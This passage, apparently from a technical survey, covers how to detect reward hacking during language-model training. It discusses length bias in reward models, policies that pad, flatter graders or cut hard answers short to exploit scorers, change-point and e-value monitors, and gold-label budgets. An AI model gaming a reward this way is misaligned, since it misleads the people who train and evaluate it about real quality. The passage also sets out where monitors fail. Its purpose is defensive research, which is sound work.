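When people had preferred the clearly shorter of two answers, the original reward model scored that answer higher 25% of the time, and the model retrained on edited pairs did so 49% of the time. Retraining removed the preference for length but left the model at chance on those pairs. Compared with the policy trained against the original reward model, the policy trained against the retrained one gave answers that were 45% shorter on average. Its ordinary win rate was also higher (32.6% versus 28.5%), as was its length-controlled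 win rate (37.2% versus 19.0%). This is good evidence that a reward model can stop rewarding length without making the policy worse.

*Disentangling Length Bias In Preference Learning Via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairer test of reward models. People had preferred the longer response in 59.8% of the evaluation pairs, so a reward model could score almost 60% by always picking the longer one. GPT-4o rewrote every pair twice, once with the preferred response longer and once with it shorter. Always picking the longer response is right for exactly half of the rewritten pairs, and most of the ordinary reward models scored no more than 60% on them. The rewriting may explain part of their low scores, because people judged the original responses, not the rewritten ones.

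An imperfect rewrite adds its own effect to the effect of length, and the direction of the error depends on the edit:

- *Shortening* can remove useful content. If padding is worthless, but the rewriter also drops a fact worth one point from a fifth of the responses, the originals will score 0.2 higher on average. Length will seem to help when it doesn't.
- *Lengthening* with filler tests words that nobody expected to be useful. A poor result shows that filler is worthless, but the model's own extra words may still contain something.
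- *Rewording* can improve the prose. Suppose an original scores 6.0 and a shorter rewrite scores 6.2. Shorter looks better. If the same rewriter produces a version at the original length and it scores 6.4, the rewriter's polish was worth 0.4 and the extra length was worth 0.2.

The last example suggests comparing two rewrites with each other instead of comparing a rewrite with the original. This cancels out any changes the rewriter makes to every text, but not the loss of facts that occurs only when it shortens one. A person has to check a sample for those missing facts.

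Automatic checks may not be enough to confirm that a rewrite changed only the intended feature. Kim and colleagues used a classifier to reject rewrites that changed the meaning, and it rejected fewer than 1% of the rewrites meant to preserve meaning. Either GPT-4o-mini, which wrote them, almost never changed the meaning, or the classifier missed changes. The permitted edits also included format changes, so some pairs meant to differ only in length may also have differed in layout. The Evaluator Stress Test had a similar problem, because extracting an answer's key information also shortens the answer.

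### When no short responses remain

Matching responses across checkpoints works only while the early and late models still write some answers of similar length. Suppose each model's response lengths are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 50 words, and the early model averages 200 words. If the late model averages 200 words too, a randomly chosen early response and late response have a 28% chance of being within 25 words of each other in length. That chance falls to 11% if the late model averages 300 words, and to 0.6% if it averages 400. Eight responses from each checkpoint make 64 possible pairs per prompt, so at an average of 400 words most prompts would have no match.

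Real models can differ much more in length. In *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, DatologyAI (2026) tried to compare two vision-language models that averaged about 30 and 1,284 tokens per answer. Their length distributions overlapped by 2.2%, and the company concluded that it could not match the pair. A regression will still produce an estimate, but only by extending the curve into a range where there are no data.

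One way around this is to compare neighbouring checkpoints, whose lengths still overlap, and add up the differences in log-odds, but the errors also accumulate. With 120 pairs per comparison and a true win rate of 50%, the interval is about 41% to 59% for a single comparison and about 33% to 67% for a chain of four. Edited pairs are better if the team can check the rewriting.

Within-checkpoint comparisons fail when the answers converge on one length, whatever that length is.

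### When training changes what length means

Matching on prompts is safe because training doesn't alter them. Matching on length can pair an unusual early answer with an ordinary late one, because training changes how long answers tend to be.

Suppose that at the start of training, 80% of answers have 200 words and four relevant facts, and 20% have 300 words and six facts. Training then teaches the model to add 100 words of filler to every answer, so 80% have 300 words and four facts, and 20% have 400 words and six facts. Early and late answers can be matched on length only at 300 words, where every early answer has six facts and every late one has four. The late model loses every matched comparison, with a third fewer facts, although the average across all its answers is still 4.4.

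Regression can lead to the same mistake. Dubois and colleagues showed this by attacking their own measure, cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters except where the answer was much better than the reference and about as long. The ordinary win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9% because the regression attributed the losses to shortness and predicted that longer answers would have won. Penalizing large length coefficients reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%. A model that learns during training to give up on hard questions with a very short answer would produce the same pattern without anybody intending it.

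Removing the effect of length also removes the value of useful detail. Hu and colleagues asked people to compare GPT-4's standard answers with answers it wrote when told to be concise, to be detailed, or to be detailed, relevant and logical. The table shows how often the instructed answers won.

| Instruction | People, standard reference | People, length-matched reference | Length-controlled AlpacaEval |
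|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 29.6% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% | 54.1% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 58.9% | 49.4% |

The length-controlled measure is meant to predict what would happen at equal length, so the middle column is the fairer standard. Against it, the gaps are 6, 2 and 10 points. The adjustment still undervalues the best answers, but by much less than Hu and colleagues suggest. They compare the last column with the first and take the gaps of up to 24 points as a fault in the measure.

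The first column also matters because readers wanted the detail, and a model that learned to supply it would have improved, even if its advantage shrank at equal length. An equal-length win rate near 50% therefore doesn't prove that training has achieved nothing. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang give the example of a worked explanation, which makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. They call their adjustment observational for this reason, and say they want to run randomized trials.

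### Features left unmatched

Two answers of equal length can still differ in headings, tone and self-praise. If the model switches from padding to flattery during training, the late model may win at equal length because the graders like being flattered, and the win will look like evidence of better content.

Controlling for one set of features can miss others that affect Chatbot Arena's rankings. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and emotional tone to a regression that already included length and formatting. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick then dropped in the rankings, and Claude 3.7 rose. Length still had far more influence than headers, with a coefficient of 0.238 compared with 0.029.

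Matching on every feature at once leaves few pairs. If 28% of random pairs match on length, a third of those also match on headings, and a third of that group also match on tone, only 3% are left. Matching only on the suspected feature is more practical, with the others included in a regression on the matched pairs to hold them fixed, much as a partial correlation does. The team should also count each of the other features in the winning and losing responses. If the late model's winning responses contain three times as much praise for the user as its losing ones, praise is the next feature to test.

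## Change-point tests on the gap between reward and quality

Within-prompt slopes and matched win rates each produce one number per checkpoint, which varies even when nothing has changed. Change-point tests separate a real shift from that noise. They can date a change after the run or raise an alarm during it.

No published study seems to have applied a formal change-point test, with a known false alarm rate, to reward and quality measurements from language-model training. Researchers have used simpler rules. Deng and colleagues mark the change at the first training step where at least half of the responses exploit the scorer, and *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* sets thresholds for the reward gap and the feature's prevalence. Mahmoud and colleagues use the step where each measure peaks, with bootstrap intervals. The formal tests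 come from factory quality control, programme evaluation and the monitoring of deployed models, and nobody has measured how well they work during training.

### Stopping after two declines

The nearest published method is a stopping rule that Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose in *EvalStop* for companies that run many training jobs on shared hardware. The rule stops a job when its score on an independent evaluation falls twice in a row, and keeps the best checkpoint. They call it a simplified change-point detector, and chose it over more sophisticated methods because operators can easily understand it.

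The rule was tested on simulated training curves for reinforcement-learning jobs. In 60% of the jobs, the evaluation score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell. In the rest it kept rising. The rule stopped 99.3% of the declining jobs and 1.5% of the healthy ones. When the noise in each evaluation had a standard deviation of 0.05, it stopped 88.9% of the declining jobs and 7.2% of the healthy ones, and at 0.12 it stopped 69.6% and 14.0%.

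The low false alarm rates depend on the healthy curves continuing to rise, but many real runs level off. If the true score is flat and the noise is independent, any three consecutive scores have a one in six chance of being in descending order. A flat run then has a 52% chance of triggering the rule within six evaluations, about the number in the main simulation, and 97% within twenty. Stopping a flat run wastes little, but the alarm would not be evidence of reward hacking. Zhang and colleagues also warn that noise persisting from one checkpoint to the next would probably raise the false alarm rate, and they say the main missing test is one on real training records.

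### Choosing a series and a scale

To put the proxy–gold gap on a common scale, a team can divide each gain by that score's within-prompt standard deviation under the starting model:

D(t) = [P̄(t) − P̄(0)] / σ_P − [Ḡ(t) − Ḡ(0)] / σ_G

The bars denote means over the test prompts. This scale, unlike the one in the Regret Gap, doesn't depend on the early part of the run.

Even on this scale, the gap widens in a healthy run. Let r be the within-prompt correlation between proxy and gold. Under exact reweighting, when the proxy gains its first standard deviation, gold gains only about r standard deviations. If r is 0.6, the gap initially grows by about 0.4 standard deviations for each standard deviation the proxy gains, even though quality is improving. The earlier worked example, where the proxy is length and quality peaks at 200 words, gives these values.

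| Mean length, in words | Proxy gain | Gold gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 140 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 180 | 1.60 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| 200 | 2.00 | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| 240 | 2.80 | 0.79 | 2.01 |

The gap reaches 0.69 while the gold score is still rising, and it doesn't change unusually when the gold score peaks. Training usually shifts probability between responses a little at a time, so the slope of the gap changes, but the gap itself jumps only if an exploit spreads to many responses between two checkpoints.

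Multiplying the proxy gain by r before subtracting removes the early widening, but it doesn't help when gold reaches its ceiling. Suppose the gold score is the share of correct answers, and it levels off at 98%. The proxy can keep rising because it also rewards clearer explanations, so the gap will widen although nothing has gone wrong. A gap can also widen because the raw scales differ. If the proxy runs from 0 to 100 and gold from 0 to 10, the gap grows by nine points for each point gold rises, even when the two scores agree perfectly.

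*Predictable GRPO* (2026) compares how fast the training reward and the held-out reward approach their plateaus, which avoids the need to choose a scale. It estimates each speed over a rolling window that covers 45% of the evaluated steps, then divides the held-out speed by the training speed. In two of its runs, with Nemotron-Mini-4B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, the ratio stayed below one throughout, so the held-out reward lagged from the beginning and the two rewards did not decouple at any particular moment. A window this long would also blur the timing of any decoupling, and the plateau is still unknown during a live run.

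For detecting decoupling, better series than the gap are the within-prompt slope of gold score on the feature and the win rate of longer responses over shorter ones from the same checkpoint. Both measure the feature's relation to quality directly, and a slope of zero or a win rate of 50% is a natural danger level. The mean gold score should have its own chart, because neither series would show a harm that affects every response equally. A change in the gap is most useful as a signal to check these three series.

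### Dating a break after the run

When the run is over, a team can fit a line with one bend:

y_t = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ) + noise

The slope is b before the break τ and b + c after it. For each candidate τ, ordinary least squares estimates a, b and c. The estimated break is the τ with the smallest sum of squared errors.

Suppose the gap, measured every 100 steps from step 0 to step 900, is 0.00, 0.12, 0.10, 0.27, 0.30, 0.58, 1.02, 1.25, 1.70 and 1.92.

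| Break at step | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|
| No break | 0.369 |
| 300 | 0.071 |
| 350 | 0.034 |
| 400 | 0.021 |
| 450 | 0.028 |
| 500 | 0.054 |

A finer search puts the break at step 410, where the slope rises from 0.08 to 0.34 per hundred steps. An approximate 95% interval contains every τ whose sum of squared errors is at most

(smallest sum) × (1 + F / (n − 4))

where n is the number of checkpoints and F is the 95% point of the F distribution with 1 and n − 4 degrees of freedom. For ten checkpoints F is 5.99, so the limit is about twice the smallest sum, and the interval runs from step 340 to step 480.

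The interval is valid only if a break exists. To test whether one does, the team can simulate many straight-line series with the same noise, run the same search on each, and count how often the improvement in fit is at least as large as in the real data. The ordinary F table doesn't work here, because a search over many break points will find some improvement even in noise around a straight line.

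A worse problem arises when the gap curves smoothly, because the fitted break then depends on the range of the data. In the length example, the gap is a quadratic function of mean length, and with evenly spaced checkpoints the best single break for a quadratic is always the middle of the data. If the run goes from 100 to 240 words, the fitted break is at 170 words. If it continues to 400 words, the break moves to 250, although the gold score peaks at 200 in both cases. Fitting the bent line to the gold score gives the same wrong breaks, because the gold score is quadratic too. The method suits an exploit whose use rises suddenly. For gradual decoupling, estimating where the within-prompt slope crosses zero works better.

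### CUSUM during the run

The standard tool for live monitoring is the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which factories use to detect small, lasting changes in a product. Let z_t be the amount by which the latest measurement has fallen below its baseline, in standard errors. Starting from S₀ = 0, compute

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k)

and raise an alarm when S_t exceeds h. The allowance k makes the sum drift back towards zero while nothing has changed. *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from an online statistics textbook, recommends setting k to half the shift that the user wants to catch quickly, so k = 0.5 for a shift of one standard error.

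In the invented run below, the true within-prompt slope starts at 1.0 gold points per hundred words and drops to 0.8 after checkpoint 4. Each measurement of the slope has a standard error of 0.2.

| Checkpoint | Measured slope | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 1.10 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 0.86 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
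| 7 | 0.66 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| 9 | 0.70 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 1.4 | 4.5 |

With h = 4, the alarm comes at checkpoint 10, the sixth after the change. No single measurement is two standard errors below the baseline, so a two-sigma rule like the one in the Evaluator Stress Test study would not have raised an alarm. The chart also gives a rough estimate of when the change began. S was last zero at checkpoint 3, which suggests that the change began at checkpoint 4, one checkpoint before it actually did.

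Statisticians describe such charts by their *average run length*, the average number of measurements until an alarm. These are the standard values for a chart with k = 0.5 that detects only falls.

| True fall, in standard errors | Run length, h = 4 | Run length, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (every alarm is false) | 335 | 931 |
| 0.5 | 26.7 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 8.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The textbook chapter gives 465 instead of 931 for h = 5, because its chart watches for rises as well.

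A delay of 8 to 10 measurements matters little in a factory that takes thousands, but it uses up almost half of a training run with 20 checkpoints. If the change comes after the midpoint, training may end before the alarm. Lowering h to 3 cuts the average delay to 6.4, but it also cuts the average number of checkpoints before a false alarm to 118, so roughly one healthy 20-checkpoint run in seven would set off an alarm. The other remedy is to make each measurement more precise, so that the same fall amounts to two standard errors.

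These delays also assume a sudden drop. If the slope instead declines by a quarter of a standard error per checkpoint, then, ignoring noise, S passes 4 at the eighth checkpoint of the decline, when the slope has already fallen by two standard errors.

Two refinements are easy to add. The first is a *head start*, which initially sets S to h/2. In the textbook's two-sided chart with h = 5, this cuts the average delay in detecting a one-standard-error shift from 10.4 measurements to 6.35, and reduces the average time to a false alarm only from 465 measurements to 430. It helps only if the problem is present from the start, so it suits a team that has just repaired its scorer and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. The second is a separate alarm for any single measurement more than three standard errors from the baseline. This rule takes 44 measurements on average to detect a shift of one standard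 error but only two to detect a shift of three, slightly fewer than CUSUM needs for a shift that large, so it would be useful for detecting an exploit that spreads within one checkpoint.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

A simpler approach is to run an ordinary significance test at each checkpoint and stop when p falls below 0.05. If each test uses fresh responses and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 checkpoints is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

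Pooling all the labels collected so far makes the tests overlap, which lowers the chance of a false positive but doesn't solve the problem. In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Patra and Jha (2026) simulated studies with no real effect and 100 looks at the accumulating data. Stopping at the first p below 0.05 gave a false positive in 37.6% of the studies.

If the number of checkpoints is fixed, the team can divide the 5% false alarm rate among them. For example, running twenty tests at 0.25% each keeps the combined rate at or below 5%. But each test then triggers only on a measured fall of at least 2.8 standard errors, so a real fall of one standard error has less than a 4% chance of triggering any given test. The method also wastes evidence because it gives five moderately bad checkpoints in a row no more weight than one.

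### Betting against the feature

*E-values* allow evidence to accumulate over repeated looks. An e-value is a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis (here, that the feature still helps) is true. It is like the money held by a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against the hypothesis at fair odds. By Ville's inequality, if the hypothesis is true, the chance that the money ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however often anyone checks. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (van Meer and Koning, 2025) gives the example that a series of fair bets has at most an even chance of ever doubling one's money. For α = 5%, the alarm goes off when the e-value reaches 20. In the simulation by Patra and Jha, an e-value procedure with this 5% limit gave false positives in 2.2% of studies.

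Park, Zecchin and Simeone (2025), in *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees*, give a betting formula for any score with known limits. For matched pairs, let q be 1 if the longer response wins and 0 if it loses, and let the hypothesis be that longer responses still win at least 60% of the time. Each pair multiplies the money by

1 − λ(q − 0.6)

where λ is the size of the bet. If λ is 5/12, a win for the longer response multiplies the money by 5/6 and a loss multiplies it by 5/4. At a win rate of exactly 60%, the average multiplier is 0.6 × 5/6 + 0.4 × 5/4 = 1, so the bet is fair. At 50%, the money grows by about 2% per pair in the long run and takes roughly 147 pairs to reach 20.

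In the invented matched comparisons described earlier, the longer response won 98 of 200 pairs at step 400. A gambler who began betting there would finish with 133, well above 20. A gambler who also bet on the pairs from the start of training, when the longer response won 126 of 200, would have only 0.0016 left after those pairs, and the later ones would raise that to just 0.21. Someone who bets from the first checkpoint loses money while the feature is still useful, and then has too little left to react when it stops being useful.

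### Starting a new bet at every checkpoint

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new bet at each observation. One version adds all the bets together:

M_t = e_t · (M_{t−1} + 1)

where e_t is the multiplier from the latest checkpoint, and the 1 is the new stake. Another replaces M_{t−1} + 1 with the larger of M_{t−1} and 1, which gives a betting form of CUSUM. An alarm at M = A guarantees an average run length of at least A when nothing has changed, even if the observations are neither independent nor identically distributed, provided that every bet is fair or worse given what came before it.

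For a run of fixed length, it is more useful to limit the chance of a false alarm during the run. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) shows that, for detectors of this type with alarm level A, the chance of a false alarm within m observations is at most m/A. An alarm level of 400 therefore keeps that chance to at most 5% over 20 checkpoints. Each checkpoint adds a stake of 1, and turning the total of 20 into 400 is as hard as turning 1 into 20.

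In this invented run, graders compare 40 pairs at each checkpoint, with the same bets as before.

| Checkpoint | Wins for the longer response, of 40 | One bet from the start | New bet at each checkpoint, summed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 24 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 25 | 0.03 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 23 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 21 | 0.03 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 19 | 0.09 | 13.5 |
| 7 | 20 | 0.21 | 32.8 |
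| 8 | 18 | 1.0 | 172 |
| 9 | 19 | 3.5 | 588 |

The summed bets pass 400 at checkpoint 9, after five checkpoints with a win rate near 50%. A gambler who knew in advance to start at checkpoint 5 would need to reach only 20, and would do so at checkpoint 8, one checkpoint earlier.

Assuming less adds more delay when the change is small. For changes that follow a long stable period, Saha and Ramdas derive an approximate delay of log A divided by half the square of the shift, measured in standard errors. With A = 400 and a shift of one standard error, the delay is about 12 checkpoints. CUSUM with h = 4 takes 8.4 checkpoints and has a similar false alarm rate over 20 checkpoints, but only if its assumptions about the noise hold. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), a review of the field, describes some extra delay as unavoidable when a test assumes less.

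### Methods for models that have stopped learning

The betting test above needs a stated limit, such as 60%. Shin and colleagues also set limits when they tested their method on the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. They used an average losing margin of at least one point before the change and an average winning margin of more than one point after it. The detector picked up the team's improvement in early 2015, after LeBron James had rejoined.

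Other methods need no limit. *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (2023) describes a method that starts a new confidence interval for the mean at every observation, keeps updating the earlier ones, and raises an alarm when no value lies in all of them. Saha and Ramdas's method also doesn't require knowing the level before or after the change. Such methods respond to any change, including an improvement, so a model that is learning normally would set them off.

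The same problem affects *conformal test martingales*, which *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) extends to monitor deployed models. The method gives each new case a strangeness score, such as the size of the model's prediction error, and ranks it among the earlier cases. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. A gambler bets that new cases will be unusually strange, for example by multiplying the money by 1.5 − p, where p is the share of cases at least as strange as the new one. For a fixed model, growing money is evidence that the data have changed. During training, the model's answers change by design, so the assumption that all cases come from one distribution is false from the first step.

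The weighted version in *WATCH* is a closer fit. It adapts to mild changes in the inputs and raises an alarm when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. Nobody has tried it on a training run, but if the input were a response's length and the outcome its gold score, it would treat longer responses as a change in inputs and decoupling as a change in the relation. However, the relation would also change if responses of the same length became more accurate, and the method can't adapt when the new lengths barely overlap with the old ones.

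Two methods for language models monitor a single output. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) treats the start of a hallucination within a response as a change point and detects it with learned forms of CUSUM. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) monitors the scores that a verifier gives to each action of an AI agent. It records the highest value of its test statistic in each of many successful attempts and sets the alarm level from those maxima. A team could calibrate a training monitor the same way on healthy runs, but it would need at least 59 of them to be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is at most 5%. Collecting that many examples is easy for agent tasks but impractical for most training runs, except very small ones.

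### Where training breaks the assumptions

Testing every checkpoint on the same prompts repeats the same sampling error. Longer answers might win 60% of the time on users' questions in general but only 55% on the 40 in the test set. That shortfall will recur at every checkpoint, so the money can grow even though nothing has changed. The simplest fix is to limit the claim to those 40 prompts. With a fixed bet size and independent verdicts, the bound holds for that claim, because differences in win rate between prompts can only lower the average product of the multipliers. To make a claim about all users' questions, the team needs fresh prompts.

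Neighbouring checkpoints also share most of their training, so a chance deviation in one may persist in the next, and CUSUM then adds the same deviation several times. Greenberg and Mannor (2020), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, had a similar problem when monitoring trained agents in simulators, because rewards within an episode were correlated over hundreds of time steps. They set their alarm level by resampling whole episodes from a reference set. Here, one could resample whole prompts with all their responses, but this captures only the noise from prompts, not chance deviations from training. Van Meer and Koning handle dependence over time by grouping observations into blocks, but twenty checkpoints in blocks of four would leave only five observations.

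The slope of gold on length can fall for much of a healthy run, as answers come to include most of what users need. CUSUM with a fixed baseline will eventually flag this decline, long before extra length stops helping. Subtracting the trend can prevent these early alarms, but it can also hide the problem completely. In the length example, the slope falls along a straight line from 2 points per hundred words to zero and then below it. A chart of deviations from that line would stay flat while quality peaked and declined. It is safer to test the slope or the win rate against a fixed limit that the team chose in advance.

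The baseline may be calibrated on too little data or on the wrong data. A baseline averaged over the first five checkpoints has a standard error 0.45 times that of a single measurement. In about one run in six, the baseline will be too high by at least that much, and every later checkpoint will seem to have fallen. For CUSUM with h = 4, an error of this size cuts the average number of checkpoints before a false alarm from 335 to about 30. The early checkpoints may also contain the change itself, as they did in the legal run.

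Measuring the baseline on the model before training avoids the second danger and reduces the first. But even if the baseline gets 16 times as many labels as an ordinary checkpoint, one run in six would have a run length of 77 or less. The betting test doesn't need a baseline estimate, because the team sets its 60% limit.

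## How many gold labels detection needs

Training already produces the responses and proxy scores that a monitor needs, and counting words or headings takes almost no compute, so gold labels are the main expense. The budget for a whole run might be 2,000 gold labels, which would not cover the 2,048 responses from a single step of the training that *Nemotron 3 Nano* describes.

### The sample size for one comparison

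Suppose a team wants to know whether the correlation between two scores fell from one checkpoint to another. With n fresh labels at each checkpoint, the difference between the Fisher-transformed correlations, z₁ − z₂, has a variance of about 2/(n − 3).

A test with a 5% false alarm rate needs a measured difference of at least 1.96 standard errors. The test's *power* is its chance of detecting a change that is real. For 80% power, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard errors past the cut-off. Setting the true difference equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

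n ≈ 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / (z₁ − z₂)² + 3

For a fall from 0.84 to 0.61, the z values are 1.221 and 0.709, so n is about 63 per checkpoint.

For matched pairs, testing whether longer responses still win half the time takes about 2.80² · 0.25/d² pairs, where d is the win rate's distance from 50%. Detecting a win rate of 45% takes about 784 pairs. The last column of the table is for a team that runs 100 tests and wants a 5% false alarm rate across all of them.

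| Change to detect with 80% power | Labels, one test | Labels, 100 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation falls from 0.84 to 0.61 | 63 per checkpoint | 145 per checkpoint |
| Correlation falls from 0.84 to 0.69 | 116 per checkpoint | 271 per checkpoint |
| Correlation falls from 0.30 to 0.10 | 361 per checkpoint | 857 per checkpoint |
| Longer response wins 45% of pairs, not 50% | 784 pairs | 1,868 pairs |

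The first two rows show drops in agreement between a judge and people, like those in the summarization runs of Akter and colleagues, where each point may have been based on seven or eight pairs. The third row is closer to monitoring a feature in practice, because a single feature such as length rarely explains much of the variation in quality. That row needs nearly six times as many labels as the first to detect a slightly smaller drop, because estimates of weak correlations vary more from sample to sample.

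Detecting a change half as large takes roughly four times as many labels. Testing against a limit fixed in advance, instead of against another noisy checkpoint, roughly halves the number needed, from 361 to 182.

### Many tests, shared prompts and noisy graders

A team that checks five features at 20 checkpoints runs 100 tests. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% false alarm rate equally among them, which raises the cut-off from 1.96 to 3.48 standard errors and multiplies the number of gold labels needed by about 2.4. Most of the increase comes from the checkpoints. Testing one feature 20 times already requires 1.9 times as many labels, and testing the other four features adds only a quarter more, because the same gold label can be used to test all five.

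The table's figures also assume independent responses. Subtracting each prompt's mean removes one label's worth of information per prompt, so with k responses to each prompt, the requirement rises from 361 labels to 360 · k/(k − 1). That is 720 labels for two responses per prompt, 480 for four and 411 for eight.

The mean gold score favours the opposite arrangement. Responses to one prompt tend to get similar scores, so extra ones add less information than responses to new prompts. The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the share of the variance in gold scores that comes from differences between prompts. With m responses per prompt, the variance of the mean grows by a factor called the *design effect*:

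1 + (m − 1) · ICC

If the ICC is 0.3, eight responses to each of 50 prompts have a design effect of 3.1, so those 400 labels are worth about 129 independent ones. The same formula applies to win rates when several pairs come from one prompt. With four pairs per prompt and an ICC of 0.1, the number of pairs needed rises from 784 to about 1,020. Subtracting each prompt's means to compute the within-prompt correlation removes most of this effect, though some remains if length helps on some prompts and hurts on others.

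Using the same prompts at both checkpoints removes much of the conflict, because a hard prompt lowers both means and its effect cancels out of the difference. If the prompts' relative difficulty stays the same, the 400 labels measure a change in mean gold as precisely as about 571 independent ones. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, measured this effect on human ratings of machine translation. Comparing two systems without pairing their scores on the same input raised the variance by an average of 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset.

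Noisy labels further increase the number needed. With a grader reliability of 0.64, true correlations of 0.30 and 0.10 appear as 0.24 and 0.08, and detecting the fall takes about 582 labels instead of 361. Having a second person grade every response would reduce the noise but use more labels in total than grading more responses once each.

A team can measure features such as length without grading, so it can also use them to choose which responses to grade. Suppose it has 16 responses to each prompt and can grade only four. If lengths are normally distributed, grading the two shortest and two longest instead of four random ones more than triples the within-prompt sum of squared length deviations. Estimating the slope of gold score on length equally precisely then takes less than a third as many labels. Choosing responses by length doesn't bias the slope of a straight-line relation, but choosing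 them by proxy score does. Grading only the shortest and longest responses exaggerates the correlation, though, and can hide a curve, so it suits only a team that already knows the relation is close to straight.

### Using a cheap judge to stretch human labels

An AI judge can score every response cheaply, but its scores are not a safe substitute for gold labels. Gao, Sicilia and Shi used an AI judge's scores alone to build 95% confidence intervals for the difference between two translation systems, and the intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time.

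*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) uses the judge differently. The judge scores all the responses, people grade a random sample of them, and the sample shows how wrong the judge is on average. If J is the judge's score and G the gold score, the estimate of mean quality is

λ · (mean of J over N ungraded responses) + (mean of G − λJ over n graded responses)

Suppose λ is 1 and the judge's mean score is 7.4 over 1,000 responses that people haven't graded. On 100 other responses, the judge's mean is 7.5 and people's is 6.6, so the judge overrates by 0.9 on average. The estimate is 7.4 − 0.9 = 6.5. A judge that overrates every response by the same amount does not bias the estimate, because the subtraction removes that amount.

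The weight λ controls how much the estimate relies on the judge. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the variance at the best λ, which works out to

(σ_G² / n) · [1 − ρ² · N/(N + n)]

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the gold scores. The n graded responses are therefore worth

n_eff = n / [1 − ρ² · N/(N + n)]

When N is much larger than n, the labels needed fall by about the fraction ρ². A judge with ρ² = 0.5 halves them.

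With a fixed λ of 1, a weak judge can increase the number of gold labels needed. The original paper, *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), includes a test on deforestation data in which a poor predictor raised the number from 35 to 40. In its test on protein data, having too few unlabelled cases raised the number from 652 to 869. Estimating λ from the data mostly avoids this. The method of Park and colleagues also adjusts the weight as labels come in. In their simulated example, the weight settled near 0.9 for a judge that was right 99% of the time, near 0.5 at 90%, and near zero at 70%.

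In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated how good a judge has to be for this to be worthwhile. Useful gains began at about ρ² = 0.4, where the labels were as useful as 1.57 times as many on average, and at least 1.36 times as many. The factor was about 2.3 at ρ² = 0.6. It could be as low as 1.06 at ρ² = 0.2, and Arawjo advises against using such a judge. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 randomly drawn human labels per condition.

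That threshold is hard to reach with pairwise comparisons. If each side wins half the time and the judge is equally accurate on both, a judge that agrees with people on a fraction *a* of pairs has a correlation of 2*a* − 1 with them. Reaching ρ² = 0.4 therefore requires 82% agreement, while the labelers in the study by Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another on only about 71% of pairs. A judge with 70% agreement has a ρ² of 0.16 and saves at most 16% of the labels. With λ fixed at 1, such a judge would make the estimate worse, because each graded pair would contribute a variance of 0.30, compared with 0.25 if the team ignored the judge, according to the variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026).

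PPI also works for slopes. The team computes the slope of the judge's scores on length over the ungraded responses, then adds the difference between the gold slope and the judge's slope on the graded ones. The gain depends on how well the judge agrees with people about responses to the same prompt, after removing the effect of length. This agreement is often weaker than the overall correlation, which is raised by prompts that are obviously hard or easy. A team should measure this agreement directly before relying on it to plan.

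Adding more AI judges is a poor substitute for human labels. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) compared the votes of a 32-model panel with the distribution of people's answers on three language-inference tasks. The panel's error matched that of 2.3 to 3.75 randomly drawn human labels per item. The models tend to make the same mistakes, and by the paper's extrapolation, even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth at most about four human labels per item.

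### How many responses people should grade

Having a judge rate everything and people rate a random part is a form of *two-stage sampling*. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works backwards from the precision the team wants. If n* human labels would be enough without a judge, and the judge rates N responses in total, then people must grade about

n = N / [1 + (N/n* − 1)/(1 − ρ²)]

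For a target of 200 and a ρ² of 0.7, detection needs 65 human labels if the judge rates 2,000 responses and 92 if it rates 400. The number never falls below n*(1 − ρ²), which is 60 here, however many responses the judge rates.

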